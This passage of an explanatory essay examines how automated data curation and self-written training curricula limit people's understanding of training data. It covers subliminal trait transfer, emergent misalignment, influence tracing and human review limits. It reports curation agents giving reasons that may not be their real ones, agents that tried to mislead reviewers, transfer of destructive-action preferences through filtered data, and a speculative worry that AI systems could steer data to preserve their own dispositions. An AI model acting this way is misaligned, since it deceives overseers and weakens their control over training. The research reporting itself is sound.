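California requires developers to disclose whether a system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation" in its development, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*. This would clearly cover a model that writes its own problems throughout training, but the law requires only a "high-level summary", so readers might learn little more than that the model used synthetic data.

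### Why did the system choose that problem?

A selection rule like DAPO's fully explains why a problem was selected. The model trained on the baker's problem because at least one of its 16 rollouts was right and at least one was wrong. Anyone with the log can check this and work out what would have changed the decision. Snowflake's engineers could not explain as fully the data fractions they had set by intuition. But DAPO's rule uses only the success rate, so it doesn't explain why the model found the problem hard or whether the problem was worth learning.

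People can read the objective a learned selector is trained on, but not how it judges a particular problem. In Actor-Curator, training moves the curator's scores towards the expected improvement in the actor, but no line of code ranks the baker's problem above one about trains. People could test the curator, for instance by changing 24 rolls to 240 and seeing whether the score changes. That would show what matters for one problem, but thousands of such tests might never produce a rule that a person could remember.

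A curation agent's written reasons can make its choices seem the easiest to understand, even when no evidence backs those reasons. Curation-Bench requires the agent to state a hypothesis, the evidence for it and the next action in each run note. Kang and colleagues found that the notes often named goals such as "increase diversity" or "balance domains" without tying them to any evidence or test, which they call "vibe optimization".

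Even when an agent gives a specific reason for a choice, it may have made the choice for another reason. Suppose it raises the quota of TextVQA examples and writes that the model had misread street signs. Those errors may have led to the change, or the agent might have raised the quota anyway and given an explanation that merely fits what it did.

A reviewer can compare the note with the script to see what the agent did, but finding out why takes an experiment. A researcher could restart the agent 40 times from the same point, removing the street-sign failures from its records in half of the restarts. If the agent raises the quota in 15 of the 20 restarts with the failures and 14 of the 20 without them, the failures made little difference. If it raises the quota in only 3 of the 20 without them, they mattered a great deal.

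### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

People could predict the effects of data by reading it if those effects depended on what the text means. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that sometimes they don't. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, describe the experiment, which goes roughly like this:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls.
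2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any response that contains more than properly formatted numbers.
4. A "student", which is a fresh copy of the same starting model, trains on the remaining lists without the instruction about owls.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed that behaviour on through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

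*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the teacher and student in these experiments had to share a base model or already behave alike. One proposed explanation is that a network's tokens are entangled, so making one more probable also makes some unrelated ones more probable. A student that starts with the teacher's weights would have the same accidental links between numbers and owls.

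Gisler and colleagues used ordinary sentences instead of numbers. Each teacher model preferred a particular animal and paraphrased sentences about other subjects, such as microscopes. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed mentions of the animal. Students of the teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The increase for eagles was 11.1 points. The effects for elephants and wolves were below 3 points, and the 3.6-point rise for owls could be chance. When the teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences insulting them, its students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, although reading those sentences would have suggested a fall.

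### How far does hidden transfer reach?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a common shortcut in fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each large table of weights W₀ and trains only a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where α sets the size of the correction. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With a rank r of 8, B has 4,000 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,000 columns, so training adjusts only 64,000 numbers. Nief and colleagues suggest that, at some ranks, the easiest way for the student to match the teacher's numbers also changes its preferences.

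Their results with wolves show how fragile the effect is. An untrained Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate was 50.4% at rank 32 but 10.3% at rank 512. More generally, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. The rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and its rate fell to 12.9% with an empty one. Llama 3.1 did not pick up the preferences at all.

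This is good evidence that hidden transfer is not a general law of training. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the results from its models, including those of Gisler and colleagues, also depend on LoRA.

When the effect occurs, it can last. Vo and colleagues trained chains of ten students, each a fresh copy of the same base model trained on numbers generated by the model before it. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one step, then by about a tenth of its remaining value at each step, reaching 21.1% after ten. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The decay may be faster in other setups, because the team used LoRA and picked two of its three starting teachers for the high share of their outputs that passed the filter.

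When the team removed the default system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still showed a shift towards the owl-loving teachers on every question. A developer who tested only the students' answers without that prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes experiments with a more serious trait, in which teacher models preferred destructive actions. After a keyword filter, an auditor model read the remaining 1,200 examples and removed one. Transfer averaged 41.8% over three runs with the auditor and 35.5% without it, so the extra check did not reduce transfer.

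Bias transfer may also depend less on a shared base model when the data is ordinary text rather than numbers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset of concise answers passed biases between model families, and none of the defences they tried could reliably detect those biases in the data.

These findings apply most directly when one model writes fine-tuning data for another. GPT-6 Astra learned partly from data that earlier GPT models wrote. OpenAI states that Astra is not a modified version of a prior model, which makes the original kind of transfer less likely. In Absolute Zero, the model instead learns from rewards for its own attempts. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports hidden transfer through synthetic agent data but does not claim that the transfer would persist under reinforcement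 learning.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Training data can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Nief and colleagues present subliminal learning as a follow-up to this work. Gisler and colleagues cite a later paper by Betley and others, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), as further evidence that narrow fine-tuning can have surprising effects.

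The two phenomena need different checks. A security expert could find the flaws in the code by reading it, but might not guess what else the model would learn from them. Reading the number lists would not have revealed any problem.

Emergent misalignment is a reason to worry about properties that a verifier doesn't measure. A unit test checks whether a program gives the right output, not whether it is secure, so a proposer and solver could fill a curriculum with insecure programs that pass every test. Fine-tuning experiments suggest that training on such programs might also affect a model's behavior outside programming, but those experiments used fixed examples and don't establish what a curriculum generated by a proposer and solver would do.

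### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

If a model picks up an odd habit, its developers would like to know which examples caused it. The most direct method is to leave one example out and train again. For an example z in a dataset D, and a behaviour B that the developers can measure,

effect of z = B(trained on D) − B(trained on D without z).

Measuring the effect of each example by removing it and retraining takes a million extra training runs for a million examples, and chance differences between runs can hide the effect. In the experiment with destructive agents, one student's transfer score rose from 8.8% to 27.8% after the auditor removed one example. The researchers attribute the jump to variation between runs rather than to the example.

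A less compute-intensive method uses gradients. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list of numbers that shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. After one small training step of size η on example z, the loss on a test question q changes by about

−η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Take a model with just two weights, and let the gradients be (3, 1) for the question and (2, −1) for the example. The sum is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so a step of 0.01 lowers the loss on the question by about 0.05. Examples with high sums make the tested answer more likely.

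LESS, the selection method that nearly matched Claude Code in Curation-Bench, relies on comparisons of this kind. They are practical for fine-tuning, but computing a gradient for every pretraining document takes about as much computation as training on the whole corpus once. The scores also apply to only one saved version of the model, so a developer who wants to follow an effect through training has to repeat the computation for other versions.

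Gradient scores are most useful when a few examples have a large influence. If 10,000 lists of numbers each contribute slightly to a model's preference for owls, no single list will have a high score. Gradient scores also miss indirect influence in a self-written curriculum. An algebra problem at step 10 may lead the proposer to write more algebra, and thousands of later problems may then shape the model. The scores attribute the influence to those later problems rather than the one at step 10.

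Researchers can sometimes locate a hidden signal when they know which models are involved. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues identified the tokens in number lists on which teacher and student would make different predictions. When they left those tokens out of the training signal, the teacher's preference did not transfer to the student. Finding the signal is much harder without knowing the teacher. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* reports that different teachers can express the same bias through different words. It also mentions a way to predict unintended biases before training, by inserting the average internal state that a dataset produces into the base model as it runs.

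### What human reviewers can check

Reading and tracing both have limits, so developers also rely on controls over how data is chosen. People set the target, and they can review samples, approve data policies and prevent the system from accessing some tests.

Sampling works well for common faults that a reader would recognise. If a share f of the tasks is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n tasks contains at least one of them is

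1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

A sample of 300 tasks has a 95% chance of including a fault that affects 1% of tasks, but only a 3% chance if the fault affects one task in 10,000. A sample also goes out of date, because the proposer may write quite different problems a thousand training steps later.

A data policy takes less time to review than the data it produces, since a short script can select 10,000 examples. Curation-Bench already puts an automatic audit between each dataset and the training run, and a person could approve the script at the same point. However, agents can mislead reviewers, and a few tried to in Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers.

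People can use held-out tests without understanding the training data. These tests revealed R-Zero's decline when its majority votes could not. But they detect only what somebody thought to test for, and only if it appears under the test conditions, so they can miss traits like the preference for owls that some models had but didn't express. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. This seems a sensible use of limited time, because a few models may have written millions of examples.

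Time may be the hardest limit to overcome. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of researchers, company staff and policy experts. One employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around 1,000 reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself. Reviewing each one for fifteen minutes would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. Toner and colleagues expect further automation to leave less time for review and produce fewer outputs that people can easily follow, while competition pushes companies to move fast.

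Some participants also worried that AI systems with unwanted goals could steer research towards those goals, which might include favouring data that preserves their own dispositions. Toner and colleagues call this speculative. The subliminal learning experiments show that data can carry a trait, but they don't show that a model would choose data for that purpose.

### Did people understand the data they picked by hand?

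One could reply that automation takes away little understanding, because people never fully understood the effects of hand-picked data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* supports that premise, since researchers could not predict a filter's effects from the character of the text. The experiments on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning also support it, because the results surprised researchers even though people had chosen the datasets.

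People can experiment on a hand-picked dataset because it is fixed before training begins. They can remove the books, for example, train again, and attribute any difference beyond noise to the books. If someone removes geometry from the start of a curriculum the model writes itself, the model may also write different algebra problems, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of geometry. Training fresh models on edited copies of the saved tasks would partly restore the fixed-dataset experiment.

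Choosing data by hand also gave people more time to notice mistakes. The Gaperon team, for example, could watch benchmark scores between changes to the data mixture. A selection rule can change the data at every step, before anyone has measured the effect of the previous batch.
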